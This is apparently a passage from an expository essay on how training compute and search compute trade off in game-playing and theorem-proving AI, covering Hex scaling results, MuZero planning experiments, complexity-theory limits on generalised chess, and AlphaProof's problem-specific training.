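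Jones notes that in a simple guessing game, a player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. He wonders whether Hex might work similarly, with each player picking the best from a pool of strategies whose size depends on its computation, but he treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

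In all those matches the programs searched 64 positions a move, as they had in training. Jones then changed the size of the search, from a single position to 512, while keeping the networks fixed. Programs of equal strength followed a regular pattern: with 10 times the training, a program could do with about a fifteenth of the search. To replace a search of *S* positions by a single evaluation, training therefore has to grow by a factor of

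10^(log *S* / log 15) ≈ *S*^0.85

At this rate, replacing a search of 64 positions takes about 34 times the training, and replacing one of 512 takes about 200 times. Once the search is down to one evaluation, there is no search left to replace. Replacing AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations would take about 530 times its training, but the rate comes from a board small enough for perfect play and may not hold for Go.

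Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training, because a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves over the whole range of positions it might meet. He was surprised to find that training compute and search compute could be exchanged at a nearly equal rate. Training is done only once, however, while search has to be repeated at every move.

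His exchange rate also gives a break-even point. Suppose a program's training consisted of a billion moves, with a 64-position search for each. Ten times as much training would take nine billion more searches and save 14/15 of a 64-position search on each later move. The extra training reduces total computation only after about 9.6 billion moves of play (9 billion ÷ 14/15). A program that will play fewer moves than that uses less computation with the shorter training and the full search.

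The strength gained from more training computation varies from game to game. Neumann and Gros measure strength so that a player's expected score is its share of the two players' combined strength. In their experiments, strength grew as a power of the training computation, with an exponent of 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, so ten times the computation added 400 × 0.55, or 220, Elo points. They calculate an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's Hex programs and don't know why it is so much higher. One possible reason they mention is that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed.

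Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows with training computation to the power of about 0.62. Ten times the training computation therefore calls for a network about four times larger, which needs correspondingly more computation per move.

Larger networks can even play worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained networks of increasing size on checkers and Oware, an African board game, and found that strength fell beyond a certain size. In these games many lines of play end in the same few positions, so late positions with little strategic importance appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks predicted the results of those positions better but did worse on the important early ones.

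### Search in training and search in play

If a network can learn in training most of what a search finds, then search should matter more while a program learns than when it plays. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. The eight tasks included Atari games, Sokoban, 9×9 Go and the control of simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program, which searches both in training and in play. None of the three versions below searched in play.

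| Use of deeper search during training | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute the training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves in the training games | 66.7% |

Either use of search in training improved the network by about 20 percentage points. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps most during learning, because it gives the network better targets and leads it to more useful positions. Shallow planning was often enough, and looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go.

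This seems to conflict with AlphaGo Zero, whose network lost 2,130 Elo points without its search. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks, most of which have no opponent looking for mistakes. A slightly worse action lowers the score a little in those tasks, while in Go it may lose the game. Scores given as a percentage of a maximum also hide differences that Elo ratings show.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained programs in unfamiliar mazes. Search could make up for small differences from the training mazes if a program's model was good enough, but search alone did not let programs play well in very different mazes.

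### What complexity theory rules out

Jones found that adding one row and one column to a Hex board multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. If that trend continued, a 13×13 board would take about 300 days, which is 7⁴, or 2,401, times the three hours for a 9×9 board.

Complexity theory studies this kind of growth. For chess, theorists consider the game on *n*×*n* boards with more pieces as *n* increases. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in this generalised game is EXPTIME-complete. That means an exponential amount of time is enough to solve it, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem for which this is true. Some of those problems provably need more than polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. So no polynomial-time method can play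 generalised chess perfectly. (The proof sets aside the fifty-move rule, which keeps games from going on very long.)

The theorem limits training and play taken together. If a polynomial-time training program could produce a network that correctly judged every position on an *n*×*n* board in polynomial time, running one after the other would solve the problem in polynomial time, which is impossible. So for a network that is always correct, either training or play must take more than polynomial time as the board grows.

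For each board size, there might be a small network that judges every position correctly, with all the exponential work done in finding it. That would be complete amortisation. Because generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, such networks exist for chess only if similarly small circuits exist for every problem solvable in exponential time. Most theorists doubt this, because it would mean that several classes of problems that seem to differ greatly in difficulty are the same. As of 2025, nobody had proved it either way.

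Answering either question would not settle the matter for ordinary chess. An 8×8 board allows a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could store a perfect move for each one, and a theorem about growth with board size doesn't limit how small a network could play perfectly on that board. The theorem also concerns perfect play in the hardest positions, which a program doesn't need to be very strong.

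### Jang's puzzle

Jang is surprised that a small network can amortise such a deep search, and this makes him wonder whether the usual theory of computational hardness is incomplete. He grants that the networks do not solve Go exactly and prove nothing about P and NP, the best-known classes of easy and apparently hard problems. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replies that hardness results describe the worst case, while the problems people care about usually have a lot of structure.

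Patel's answer seems right. The ring attacks on KataGo support it, because they steer the game into positions that rarely came up in training. Structure explains how a small network can do so much, and suggests where the network will fail.

Jang adds that some quantities are easier to predict than others. Nobody can predict exactly which stones will be on the board a hundred moves from now, because a single stone can change everything that follows, but a network can estimate who will win. Similarly, a weather forecaster cares about the path of a hurricane rather than the wind at every point.

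Patel's counterexample is a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled code. A good one changes the code completely when the input changes slightly. Finding an input that produces a given code is a search problem, but a wrong guess gives no sign of whether the search is getting closer, and examples of solved codes should not help with a new one. If hash functions work as intended, training cannot replace this search. Jang points out that cryptographers have not been able to prove that no shortcut exists.

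### Training for a single problem

Mathematical proof has some of the structure of a game, but a hard new theorem may look little like those a network has seen. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program modelled on AlphaZero, looks for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) how it learned from millions of problems automatically translated into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the number as 80 million.

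For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the question. It generates many variants of the problem and trains on those and the original instead of its general collection of problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, but needed days to do so. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) equates the combined result with a silver medal.

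The extra training works like a search, but the program stores what it finds in the network's parameters instead of in a tree. In Jones's terms, it falls between improving one position and improving all of them. The general training had not taught the network everything it needed for the hard problems, though it gave the program a much better starting point.

The break-even calculation also changes, because the extra training is for a single problem. A chess network's training compute is spread over millions of moves, but a theorem needs to be proved only once, so there may be no later decisions to spread the compute over. AlphaProof also had no stronger mathematician to imitate. Lean could check a proof but not suggest one, so AlphaProof had to find the proof before it could learn from it.
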